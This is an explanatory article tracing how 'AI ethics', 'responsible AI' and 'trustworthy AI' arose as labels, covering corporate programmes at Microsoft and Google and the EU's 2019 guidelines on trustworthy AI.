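# From "AI ethics" to "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI" in companies and the EU

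## What do "AI ethics", "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI" mean?

"AI ethics", "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI" are three labels for the effort to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from harming people and make it serve them. Universities, companies, governments and campaign groups use these labels for work that ranges from philosophical argument to software testing. Much of that work deals with the same worries: systems that treat some groups worse than others, decisions that nobody can explain, misuse of personal data, and machines that fail in dangerous ways.

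"AI ethics" is the oldest of the three labels. From about 2017, technology companies that had spoken of ethics began using "responsible AI" in the names of their teams, standards and reports. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), a panel of 52 members, built its 2019 guidelines around "trustworthy AI", and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did the same in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. Many organisations kept the older label. The motives for the change are disputed. Organisations gave some reasons, and critics have suggested others, including "ethics washing", which means using ethical language or bodies to look good or delay regulation without changing conduct.

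### What each label describes

The ordinary meanings of "ethics", "responsible" and "trustworthy" roughly distinguish the three terms. AI ethics is the study and debate of what is right and wrong in building and using AI, though companies also use the name for teams and principles that claim to apply it. "Responsible" normally describes people and organisations that answer for what they do, so responsible AI makes most sense as a label for an organisation's conduct, meaning its rules, reviews and tools for developing and using AI acceptably. "Trustworthy" describes something others can safely rely on, and trustworthy AI is AI that meets a stated list of requirements, such as safety, transparency and fairness.

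When a bank wants to use software to decide on loans, someone who asks whether a machine should make such decisions at all is doing AI ethics. The bank is practising responsible AI if a committee must approve the software before launch and a named manager answers for its errors. The software itself may count as trustworthy AI if it passes tests for accuracy, equal treatment and data protection.

Some published definitions follow this rule, but many do not. Accenture, a consultancy, follows it by defining responsible AI as "the practice of designing, developing, and deploying AI with good intention" (quoted in *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, Tollon and Vallor's 2025 history of the label for a British research programme). *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen, 2024) instead says that responsible AI "ensures users' trust through ethical ways of decision making",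 which describes how the AI makes decisions and leaves out the organisation. *Responsible AI* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AI ethics as "the collective understanding and societal expectation regarding AI", which sounds more like a settled set of demands than an inquiry. It also says that trustworthy AI underscores "the crucial role of institutional, software, and hardware mechanisms", which extends the term beyond the properties of a system to include institutions.

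"Trustworthy" is also ambiguous. People can trust a system that does not deserve it, and Tollon and Vallor report a worry that the label confuses "trusted" with "trustworthy" by treating software as if it were a person. Philosophers usually take trust to be reliance plus something else, such as goodwill or a commitment, and it is hard to see what that would be in a loan model.

Writers also disagree about which label contains the others. Hogenhout (2021), in *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations*, puts ethics at the top and treats "responsible" and "trustworthy" as brand names for different sets of ethical principles. The expert group made "trustworthy" the broadest term, requiring such AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, so ethics is one part of three. Göllner and colleagues prefer "responsible", with ethics as an ingredient and trust as an outcome. *Responsible AI* (2026),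 a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, first defines the term through "practices and governance mechanisms". It then lists qualities that AI systems should have in a table that cites the EU's guidelines on trustworthy AI, the NIST framework and a UNESCO recommendation on ethics. Used this way, "responsible AI" covers nearly everything. Tollon and Vallor identify four current senses of the term: a research agenda, a governance ambition, a desired type of product, and the community of people who work on these things.

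Hogenhout thinks the brand names matter far less than the principles behind them. Göllner and colleagues provide a partial test of whether those principles are the same under each name. They searched four databases for papers from 2020 and 2021 and kept 254. Authors often used "responsible AI" interchangeably with "ethical AI" or "trustworthy AI", and only five papers set out what defines responsible AI. They then compared the terms that appear in definitions of responsible, trustworthy, ethical and human-centred AI, and found that 24% appeared in all four groups: explainability, safety, fairness, accountability, ethics, security, privacy and transparency.

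The 24% overlap is tentative because it rests on about twenty definitions, only one of them for human-centred AI. The search also required the word "privacy" together with a form of "ethics", "explain" or "trust", and it did not look for "responsible", so the count of five is a poor measure of how often scholars define that label. The labels share a common core, but about three quarters of the terms fall outside it. "Trustworthy" has the most vocabulary of its own, and the terms found only in its definitions form the second-largest block in the comparison.

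### Where the words come from

People have debated the ethics of computers for almost as long as computers have existed. Borenstein, Grodzinsky and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics*, note that Terry Bynum, a historian of computer ethics, dates the field's beginning to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's writings of 1948 and 1950. The philosopher Walter Maner coined the name "computer ethics" in the 1970s for "ethical problems aggravated, transformed, or created by computer technology", and taught courses on the subject around the United States.

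The founders of computer ethics disagreed about whether computers create new moral problems. Deborah Johnson, who published the textbook *Computer Ethics* in 1985, held that they gave old moral problems a new twist. Maner thought they created problems that would not otherwise have existed. James Moor, also in 1985, tried to explain why computers would be special in this way. He pointed to their "logical malleability", meaning that they can be shaped to do any activity that consists of inputs, outputs and logical operations between them. New uses therefore keep appearing for which there are no policies, and sometimes no suitable concepts either. Tollon and Vallor observe that scholars still ask whether AI creates new moral problems or gives old ones a new twist.

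A more practical tradition developed alongside this debate. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, adopted guidelines for its members' conduct in 1966 and a code of ethics in 1992. Donald Gotterbarn, who led work on that code, wanted to limit computer ethics to actions that individual professionals control. So before anyone applied the word to AI, "ethics" already meant both an open debate and a code for practitioners. The AI ethics principles that companies later published are closer to the code.

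The term "responsible AI" has a forerunner in European research policy, "responsible research and innovation" (RRI), an approach to steering new technologies that took shape between about 2011 and 2013. RRI drew on technology assessment, which is social research on a technology's effects beyond its expected market benefits and risks. In 2013, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten described RRI as caring for the future through "collective stewardship of science and innovation in the present". René von Schomberg, another main theorist of RRI, argued that responsibility for modern innovations attaches mainly to the properties of the product "and less to the privileged owners and creators of the technology". The doubt over whether "responsible" describes a product or the people behind it is therefore older than responsible AI.

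Responsible research and innovation (RRI) dealt with emerging technology in general, such as synthetic biology. Tollon and Vallor count it as part of the background of responsible AI because both are attempts to give "responsible" a meaning that fits new technology. The two are similar in this way, but that does not show that any company took the word from RRI.

"Trustworthy" has closer ties to computer security and engineering. Zhang and colleagues connect trustworthy AI with research on detecting attacks and protecting private data, and note its influence in cybersecurity. When they grouped AI papers from 2015 by topic, they found five starting points: AI itself, computer security, internet privacy, encryption and computer networks. They interpret these as the technical profile of the field before it had its present vocabulary, though the result partly reflects their method, since "security"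 and "privacy" were among the search terms. Göllner and colleagues include formal verification among the proposals they summarise under trustworthy AI. This means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, which is harder for AI because models that learn from data behave probabilistically. In such work, engineers earn trust by showing that a system meets its specification. The label "trustworthy AI" also usually comes with a list of requirements, but this similarity shows only that the label and the engineering approach are related.

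### When organisations took up each label

Tollon and Vallor found that "responsible AI" emerged in 2017 among AI companies and large consultancies, as a "reassuring-sounding banner" for research on making products meet social expectations. Zhang and colleagues traced the phrase "responsible artificial intelligence" back to a 2015 publication. Most of the dates below come from Tollon and Vallor's history.

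- 2017: companies and consultancies began to use "responsible AI". In the same year DeepMind, a Google subsidiary, set up a research unit called DeepMind Ethics & Society.
- 2018: Google published its "AI Principles" and OpenAI its "Charter". Tollon and Vallor class both as responsible AI guidelines, although neither title contains the phrase.
- 2019: Facebook, now Meta, formed a responsible AI team and also announced 7.5 million dollars for an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich. The expert group issued its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. In June China's science ministry released governance principles under the heading "Develop Responsible Artificial Intelligence", as Zhang and colleagues record.
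- 2021: UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.
- 2022: a British public research funder opened a call titled "Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem".
- 2023: NIST published its framework, with trustworthy AI as the goal.

All three terms were in use in 2019, which suggests that they did not neatly replace one another. Facebook used "responsible" for the work of its own staff and "ethics" for that of the academics it paid. The EU's expert group put both "ethics" and "trustworthy" in one title, and a Chinese ministry chose "responsible", the word American companies were using.

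### How far did usage drift?

Scholars kept using the word "ethics". Borenstein and colleagues searched Google Scholar for articles and books with both "AI" (or "artificial intelligence") and "ethics" (or "ethical") in the title. They found 10 for 2015, 45 for 2017, 128 for 2018 and 334 for 2019. The count for 2020 had reached 342 before the year was over. The count grew fastest in the years when companies were adopting "responsible AI". The number of publications on AI ethics in Scopus, a database of scholarly literature, kept rising from 2020 to 2023, according to *Towards a Privacy and Security-Aware Framework for Ethical AI* (2024). The Montreal AI Ethics Institute still calls its periodic survey *The State of AI Ethics Report*, and lists volumes from June 2020 to November 2026.

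"Responsible AI" was a business label before it became an academic topic, whereas "ethics" had decades of scholarship behind it before companies named teams after it. Zhang and colleagues searched for the exact phrase "responsible AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords in the Web of Science, a selective index of journals and conference papers, and had found 380 articles by November 2023. Academic work under that name began in 2019 and increased sharply from 2021. (Their much larger total of 17,799 articles covers AI papers on themes such as fairness, privacy or security, whether or not they use the phrase.) The 380 articles are not directly comparable with the "ethics" counts, which come from Google Scholar, because it covers far more material than the Web of Science.

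The AI Index has changed its label for this subject from "ethics" to "responsible AI". Its 2021 edition had a chapter called "Ethical Challenges of AI Applications", which Zhang, Mishra and colleagues (2023) later reprinted in *Trends in AI ethics*. The chapter was called *Technical AI Ethics* in 2022 (Ngo and Sakhaee) and 2023 (Stanford HAI), then *Responsible AI* in 2024 (Reuel), and it kept that name in 2025 and 2026. Its contents changed too. The 2022 chapter dealt largely with measures of bias and toxic language in models, and the 2024 chapter added incidents, risk mitigation and data governance. In 2023 Stanford HAI called FAccT, a yearly meeting on fairness, accountability and transparency, "a leading AI ethics conference", but in 2026 it included FAccT among six conferences whose papers it searched for "responsible AI" research. It counted 1,521 such papers in 2025, up from 1,278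 in 2024.

Hiring Lab (2025), the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that the share of AI job postings with responsible AI terms rose from almost nothing in 2019 to 0.9% in 2025, on average across 22 countries. This figure cannot show whether companies moved from "AI ethics" to "responsible AI", because the search terms included both, along with "ethical AI", "AI governance" and "AI safety". If a firm replaced one of these terms with another, the total would stay the same. The study does illustrate how easily "responsible AI" now serves as the collective name for all of them.

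Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders in several regions, but had no respondents in China. In 2025, only 5% of organisations gave the main responsibility for AI governance to internal audit or ethics, compared with 4% in 2024. More gave it to information security (21%), risk and compliance (19%) or roles dedicated to AI governance (17%) in 2025. Two years of data are too few to show what happened after 2017.

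None of these series includes separate counts of the three labels in company reports or job titles. The evidence of a change among companies and governments comes from the names they gave their teams, standards and laws.

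## Why did Microsoft, Google and other companies choose "responsible AI"?

Few people who worked under the title "responsible AI" have publicly explained the choice of word. Most explanations come from scholars and critics, who infer a motive from what the companies did. Microsoft is the clearest case because it first had a committee with "ethics" in its name, then moved much of that committee's work to an office with "responsible" in its name.

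### Microsoft moves from advice to rules

Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded the Aether committee in 2016, according to *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website. Natasha Crampton, the company's Chief Responsible AI Officer, gives the year as 2017 in Microsoft's *Seven things to know about Responsible AI*. Aether, which stands for "AI and ethics in engineering and research", brought together specialists in technology, ethics, law and policy to recommend how Microsoft should develop and release AI.

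In 2017 one of Aether's working groups proposed a test for projects that needed special review before release. A project counted as a "sensitive use" if its use or misuse had a significant probability of doing any of these things:

- causing a person significant physical or psychological injury;
- harming a person's legal position or life opportunities, such as access to credit, education, work, healthcare or housing;
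- restricting or undermining human rights, such as freedom of expression or freedom from discrimination.

Reviewers studied each case, compared it with earlier decisions and wrote guidance for the product team. When a case raised new questions, Aether took it to Microsoft's senior leaders, often with several options and the trade-offs of each. These reviews led Microsoft to turn down some customers and limit what it would do for others. For example, Microsoft refused a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition on its officers' body and dashboard cameras. The company dates its "red line" on that use to 2018 (Microsoft, 2021).

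Microsoft created the Office of Responsible AI in 2019, and the office then took over the reviews. The office and Aether's experts wrote the Responsible AI Standard, which turns Microsoft's AI principles into requirements for product teams. Aether continued to advise on new problems. Microsoft borrowed the structure from its privacy, security and accessibility programmes. A central hub sets the rules, and appointed "champs" in engineering and sales teams spot problems and help colleagues assess them.

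Microsoft issued the first version of its Responsible AI Standard internally in autumn 2019 and tested it with ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams. Some of them struggled with its open-ended considerations and asked for more concrete requirements, so the second version set requirements under each principle. Microsoft released this version to the public in June 2022 (Microsoft, 2022). Under it, a team fills in an impact assessment, checks whether its system is a sensitive use, and reports it to the Office of Responsible AI if so. The team must repeat the check at least once a year.

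Microsoft's move from "ethics" to "responsible" was partly a move from advice to rules, since Aether made recommendations and the Standard binds product teams. But the review of sensitive uses began under Aether, and its criteria have hardly changed since. Microsoft also set its limits on police facial recognition before the office existed. The office made the review process more formal and put a permanent team in charge of it.

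Microsoft had a separate Ethics and Society team, which helped product designers anticipate harm. The company laid off the team in March 2023, as the technology newsletter Platformer reported in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The team had about 30 people in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers, and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, then told staff that Microsoft's leaders were pressing to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed". He also said the team was "evolving" and would not go away.

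Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people responsible for AI principles in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI, which stayed open. Former employees thought this overlooked what the ethics team did. One said that colleagues read the office's principles but did not know how to apply them, and that the ethics team showed them how and wrote rules where none existed. The former employees were defending their own team, but their account gives reason to doubt that "ethics" was the abstract part of the work and "responsible AI" the practical part.

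The programme has grown since then. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a rebuilt Standard, with one chapter for AI that Microsoft develops and another for other companies' AI applications that it deploys. The company conducted more than 450 sensitive-use reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, compared with just over 200 in the 18 months to January 2021, so the monthly rate has roughly tripled. It also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI features and products before release. These counts don't show how often a review changed or stopped a product. In its summary of the report, *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), Microsoft says that it has been building a "responsible AI program" for nearly a decade, which applies the newer label to the years when the main body was an ethics committee.

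### Google uses both words

Google had "ethical" and "responsible" teams at the same time. Jen Gennai founded an "Ethical ML" (machine learning) team, helped write Google's AI Principles in 2017, and founded the Responsible Innovation team in 2018, according to her Stanford Law School biography. Google's own profile, *Jen Gennai*, calls what appears to be the Ethical ML team the "product fairness testing team". Responsible Innovation checked Google's projects against the AI Principles.

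Google also had a research team called Ethical AI, led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Google executives had demanded that she retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune. Gebru said Google fired her by email, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google locked Mitchell out of its network in January 2021 and fired her in February.

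The same month, Google put the Ethical AI team and several other fairness teams under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, whose new unit had "Responsible AI" in its name. Croak said that researchers in the field disagreed about basic principles. "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" she asked. She called the conflict polarising and hoped for a more diplomatic conversation.

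A year later, in *Lift as you lead*, an interview on Google's blog (Jana, 2022), Croak and Gennai each defined "responsible AI". Croak called it "the technical realization of our AI Principles" and described measuring how systems perform on fairness, privacy and other qualities, then fixing the gaps. Gennai described deliberate steps to make technology work as intended and avoid harm, and said the key was "ethical deployment". Their teams, more than 200 people in all, divided the work accordingly. Croak's did research and built tools, while Gennai's set policy and carried out "ethical assessments". The interview also calls the AI Principles "Google's ethical charter", so responsible AI here means the work of putting ethical principles into practice.

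Google restructured its Responsible Innovation team in January 2024, and Gennai stopped leading it. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, published by OODA Loop, summarises a press report that relied on four people familiar with the changes. The team had carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the Bard chatbot. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details. Gennai became an AI ethics and compliance adviser, so Google still used the word "ethics" in at least one job title.

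In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons or for uses likely to cause harm, as Tollon and Vallor note. This matters more than most of the name changes because the promise ruled out some projects altogether, whereas reviewers can approve any project their rules allow.

Meta's responsible AI team worked from five "pillars", such as "fairness and inclusion" and "transparency and control". Meta broke up the team in 2023 and moved most of the staff into the group building generative AI products. Teams with "ethics" or "responsible" in their names lost influence when companies hurried to release generative AI.

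### What the people with the titles said

Rumman Chowdhury became Accenture's first global lead for responsible AI in January 2017. She avoided "ethical AI" in her title because it was not her role "to tell people what morality is or what ethics are", as she told Joshua New in *5 Q’s for Rumman Chowdhury, Global Lead for Responsible AI at Accenture*. The companies she visited already had stated values, and she helped them apply those values to AI. One client, a bank, worried about the effect of AI on jobs, a concern that came directly from its own code of business ethics. Chowdhury also said that arguing about what counts as "harm" can land people in a "pit of philosophy". She found such discussions interesting, but thought practitioners had to move past them and deliver answers.

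That reason makes sense for a consultancy, whose clients hold different values and are unlikely to pay to be told what is moral. But this is Chowdhury's explanation, and Accenture may not have had the same reason. Accenture hired her into a new role that nobody had yet defined, and she does not say who chose the title.

In *What Pop Culture Gets Wrong* (2023), a podcast from the law firm Ropes & Gray, Chowdhury said the field began as ethical AI, but "people got squeamish about ethics because it implies moral frameworks". She said "responsible" then made people uneasy too, because they asked "Responsible to whom? Does responsible mean liable?", and the word became "trustworthy". The change was less orderly than she describes, since organisations were using all three labels in 2019. Her account of the discomfort is still valuable, because she worked in the field at Accenture and later at Twitter.

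Croak, Gennai and Crampton explain what responsible AI involves, but not why it is called that. Crampton says that Microsoft set up its office to take a comprehensive approach, "much like we do for Privacy, Accessibility, and Security". This explains why Microsoft has an office with rules, but not why it isn't called an office of AI ethics.

### What scholars and critics infer

Tollon and Vallor give "one possible reason" for the choice. Calling work "responsible" already implies that it is good, so a company can leave "good" undefined. "Ethics", by contrast, is an attempt to find out what is right, which may show that people were asking the wrong question. It also includes questions about what it means to be human in the face of AI, which companies may not want to answer or even ask.

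This is an inference, but Chowdhury's remarks support it, since she wanted to start from values that the client already held. Croak's statements also fit. In 2021 she asked whose definition of fairness to use, and in 2022 she described responsible AI as carrying out principles that Google had already adopted. Microsoft's practices fit less well, because its responsible AI training taught employees to ask "Why are we building this AI system?" and its reviewers deliberate over cases that have no precedent. So a company can ask open questions as part of "responsible AI", though it also decides which questions to ask and who answers them.

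Tollon and Vallor also suggest that "responsible" seemed to demand less expertise. "Ethics" seems to require people who understand values, justice and fundamental rights, while "responsible" can sound like something engineers achieve with checklists, impact assessments and fairness tests. Croak's phrase "technical realization" comes close to this. The word may have sounded that way to engineers, but both companies also drew on other expertise for this work. Gennai's team at Google included ethicists, social scientists and human rights specialists, and Microsoft's Aether drew on ethics and law.

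Microsoft's history also suggests that "responsible" suits rules and named owners, though companies did not need the word to have either. A "Chief Responsible AI Officer" sounds like someone who answers for a programme, and a "Responsible AI Standard" sounds like something a team can meet or fail to meet. But other companies built similar structures around "ethics". IBM had an AI Ethics Board, and the software company SAP had an AI ethics steering committee of senior leaders, as de Laat (2021) records in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*. Professional societies had also had codes of ethics for decades.

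The dates are evidence against the idea that companies first chose "responsible AI" because public disputes had damaged the word "ethics". Accenture created its responsible AI post in 2017, Google founded Responsible Innovation in 2018 and Microsoft opened its office in 2019, all before Gebru's departure. The idea is more plausible for Google in February 2021, when it placed its Ethical AI team, whose name had been in the news for months, under the heading "Responsible AI". But Google had been using "responsible" for three years by then, and Croak did not mention the name as a reason for the change.

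The last common explanation is self-regulation. Tollon and Vallor trace responsible AI, as a form of governance, to technology companies' desire, and sometimes need, to regulate themselves. That helps explain why companies wrote principles and set up reviews, but not why they preferred "responsible" to "ethics", since critics had already accused companies of using "ethics" to keep regulation away. Some companies also asked for more than self-regulation. De Laat found that about ten of the 24 he studied publicly said that AI urgently needed government regulation. Most of the ten wanted it to concentrate on high-risk uses, which they presented as a middle way between leaving AI alone and banning technologies. Companies may still have selfish reasons to support moderate regulation.

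*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, draws on earlier scholarship to argue that companies tend to favour procedural words such as "safety", "trust" and "responsibility", and to sideline political language and talk of justice. On this view, the important contrast is between words that fit easily into a company's procedures and words that challenge its power. "Ethics" can be either kind of word, depending on who uses it.

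### What companies did under the name "AI ethics"

All of these explanations depend on "ethics" having meant something more open or demanding inside companies than "responsible AI" does. Interviews from the period cast doubt on this. In *What is ‘ethical AI’ and how can companies achieve it?*, published by Ohio State News, Dennis Hirsch and Piers Norris Turner report that between late 2017 and early 2019 they and their colleagues interviewed 23 managers who handled AI ethics at major companies. The managers' titles ranged from privacy officer to data ethics officer.

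The managers looked first to published ethics principles and found them insufficient. Many sets competed, and principles such as justice and autonomy are open to interpretation and can conflict. One manager tried to turn human rights principles into questions for software developers and "stopped after 34 pages". The managers turned instead to committees, checklists, impact assessments and outside advice. Hirsch and Turner conclude that AI ethics in practice consisted mainly of management structures for spotting and reducing threats. Companies pursued it largely for strategic reasons, to keep the trust of customers, partners and employees, and to forestall or prepare for regulation.

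Much of what people now associate with "responsible AI" was therefore already happening under the name "AI ethics". On this evidence, the newer label described the work more accurately, and the change of name did not turn moral inquiry into risk management, because the work had involved little moral inquiry before. But the sample is small and the interviews overlap with the years when companies were adopting the new label, so they cannot show what AI ethics was like at companies such as Microsoft and Google before 2017.

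De Laat searched the web for public evidence of what 24 companies had done to act on their AI principles. All 24 built their own AI and had committed to principles either on their websites or by joining the Partnership on AI, an industry-led coalition. Fourteen had announced no concrete changes in how they governed AI. Two had made their teams more diverse, and eight had set up bodies such as ethics committees or review boards. Half of the 24 had produced no training or software tools for responsible AI. Google, Microsoft and IBM had produced far more than the others, including extensive training material and free tools for detecting bias and explaining a model's decisions.

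The study also shows that the change of label was only partial by early 2021. Among the 19 companies with their own stated principles, six used "ethics" or "ethical" to describe them, five used "responsible", one used both, and seven used neither. Samsung, Sony and Salesforce were among those that used "ethics". For three of the five companies that used "responsible", de Laat gathered the principles from several documents.

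De Laat tested whether such companies were guilty of ethics washing. He concludes that Google, Microsoft and IBM were not guilty of *mere* ethics washing, because they had done substantial work. This defence is fair but limited, since free software tools can be useful and still leave the important decisions to the company, and de Laat notes that none of the three had an outside ethics advisory group at the time. For the companies where he found nothing, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because he could count only what they had published in English.

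Tollon and Vallor warn that companies can use the newer term as a cover too, by defining "responsible AI" narrowly enough to suit themselves. Several practitioners interviewed for *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024) said that bad publicity about companies that had mistreated or cut their responsible AI teams gave rivals a reason to stand out by doing better. But one observed that companies were now competing "on demonstrating responsibility", which is not quite the same as being responsible.

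The most recent evidence suggests that responsible AI work in companies has become more established but is still not secure. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people working in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. It found that awareness had grown, the work had become more professional and routine, and more companies were using toolkits and guidelines. But practitioners still often lacked training and support from their organisations, and many tools did not fit their daily work. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, while only nine studies included anyone from Asia.

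## Why did the EU and NIST choose "trustworthy AI"?

Unlike most companies, the EU's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence explained in writing why it chose the word "trustworthy". In its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), the group reasoned that people may hold back from using AI unless it is "demonstrably worthy of trust", and that Europe would then miss much of AI's economic and social benefit. NIST had less choice, because the US Congress had already told it, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, to write a voluntary framework for "trustworthy" AI systems.

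It is not clear who coined the phrase. In *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, Freiman (2022) could not find its source but connects its early popularity with the expert group's draft.

### Trust as a way to get people to use AI

In April 2018, the European Commission published an AI strategy that aimed to increase investment in AI, prepare for social and economic change, and create a suitable ethical and legal framework. Two months later, the Commission set up the expert group to write ethics guidelines for those who build and use AI, and recommendations to governments on policy and investment. Smuha (2019), the lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, notes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that many governments and organisations had already issued ethical principles, and that companies in the EU's single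 market could not tell which ones to follow.

The group argued in its draft that an ethical approach makes users trust AI, that trust makes them more willing to use it, and that wider use brings economic and social benefits. It called this "responsible competitiveness" and hoped that ethics would inspire "a unique brand of AI" from Europe. The Commission used the same economic argument in its White Paper on AI of February 2020, which named lack of trust as a main obstacle to wider use.

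In this argument, ethics is a means to trust, which is the result Europe wants. That helps explain why the group called its goal "trustworthy" rather than "ethical" AI. "Trustworthy" can also cover technical quality more easily. For example, a hospital may buy a diagnostic system with good intentions and still harm patients if the system misreads their scans.

The argument's weak step is from trustworthy AI to trust, because people often trust things for reasons other than trustworthiness. Hasselbalch and Søe point out that people trusted DeepMind with their health data and Facebook with their personal data, although such companies may not deserve it. If people use AI whether or not it is trustworthy, the commercial case for making it trustworthy is weaker than the group assumed.

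### What the guidelines ask for

The group published its final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. It used "lawful, ethical and robust" to mean AI that complies with existing law, respects ethical principles and values, and is sound both technically and in its social setting.

Starting from fundamental rights, the group set out four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how a system works and why it reached a decision). It then derived seven requirements from them, which the Commission summarises in its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019):

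- **Human agency and oversight:** people can make informed decisions and keep proper control of the system.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** the system is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
- **Privacy and data governance:** the organisation protects personal data and controls its quality and who has access to it.
- **Transparency:** people can trace and understand decisions, and know when they are dealing with AI.
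- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** the system benefits everyone, including future generations, and takes account of the environment.
- **Accountability:** auditors can assess the system, and people it harms can get redress.

An assessment list turns each requirement into questions. For a bank's loan software, the principle of explicability leads to the requirement of transparency, and the bank then has to ask whether it can trace a refusal and explain it to the applicant. Organisations tested the list between June and December 2019, and the group issued a final version in July 2020 as a self-assessment checklist, with no outside body checking the answers.

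The December 2018 draft had two components instead of three: an "ethical purpose", which combined fundamental rights, existing law and ethical values, and technical robustness. The draft received more than 500 comments. Many commenters complained that it mixed up ethics and law, and some suspected ethics washing. The group then appointed a small legal task force, as Smuha recounts, and made "lawful" a separate component. So the group narrowed the role of ethics partly to make clear that ethics could not replace law.

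The group also dropped beneficence, or "do good", which was one of the five principles in its draft. Smuha lists it among the points that most divided the members. The final principles are mostly about protecting people from harm and unfair treatment, although "societal and environmental well-being" keeps some of the idea of doing good.

### The lost "red lines"

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, was responsible for drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He worked on them with Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, the two held workshops and proposed limits on research into autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI that hides what it is. Industry members then pressed the group to remove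 the term "red lines". The final text contains neither that term nor "non-negotiable", and treats such uses as "critical concerns".

Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association Digitaleurope, had made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Industry was well represented. In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Only four of the 52 were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta included lobbying associations in their count of industry members, which brought it to 26, half of the group.

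Smuha's account makes industry look less dominant. The group adopted the guidelines by consensus, and no member used the option to write a dissenting opinion. She reports that on some of the most controversial points, members did not divide along the lines of industry, academia and civil society. Klöver and Fanta's own reporting supports this in one case. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as machines that become conscious or escape human control. Two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if it stayed, and it ended up as a footnote.

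Metzinger went too far when he also complained that no non-negotiable principles were left. In the final text, the group described some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, and wrote that a system should not go ahead in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. But under the guidelines, the organisation that builds or uses the system decides whether such a trade-off exists, a decision that a list of forbidden uses would have taken away from it.

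### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Metzinger also objected to the name. In an April 2019 op-ed, partly reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He argued that good, robust AI can help an untrustworthy company or government behave unethically more effectively. He concluded that the phrase was about "developing future markets", with ethical debate as decoration for an investment strategy.

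Metzinger still thought the guidelines were the best in the world. The mathematician Haggstrom (2019), who had helped him with some unused drafts, quotes him as calling their legal basis in European values "excellent". Metzinger later told Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine for academics, that Europe had already lost parts of the technology race to the United States and China, and that ethically trustworthy technology could be its selling point. This suggests that he objected less to a market for trustworthy AI than to using the name without firm limits on what companies may do.

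The philosophical objection rests on the idea that trust requires goodwill or commitment as well as reliance, which is why a friend can betray someone but a bridge can't. AI systems have neither goodwill nor obligations, so on this view it makes no sense to call them either trustworthy or untrustworthy.

Freiman warns that if people treat a system as the thing that deserves or betrays their trust, they may stop examining those who designed, sold and used it. He cites the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who argues that when AI causes damage, we need to be able to hold the humans behind it accountable. The philosopher Mark Ryan wants to replace the term "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

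After critics of the draft raised this objection, the expert group widened the term, adding a paragraph to explain that trustworthy AI includes the people and organisations that develop and use a system as well as the system itself. That answers the claim that the phrase is nonsense, since people and organisations can be trustworthy. It is a weaker answer to Metzinger's example of the bad company, because most of the seven requirements describe the system, and a company could meet many of them while using the system for a bad purpose.

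Other philosophers defend the phrase. Freiman reports that Matthias Braun, Hannah Bleher and Patrik Hummel reject the narrow view of trust, since people also trust prostheses, guide dogs and institutions. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) accepts that AI has no goodwill, but argues that trust in AI and trust between people are separate ideas with a common core. It argues that "trustworthy" should cover the ethical choices in how people design and use a system, which "reliable" leaves out. A loan model could predict repayment reliably and still treat some applicants unfairly. A later reply, *Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024), adds that the objection assumes people mean "trust" literally when they talk about AI.

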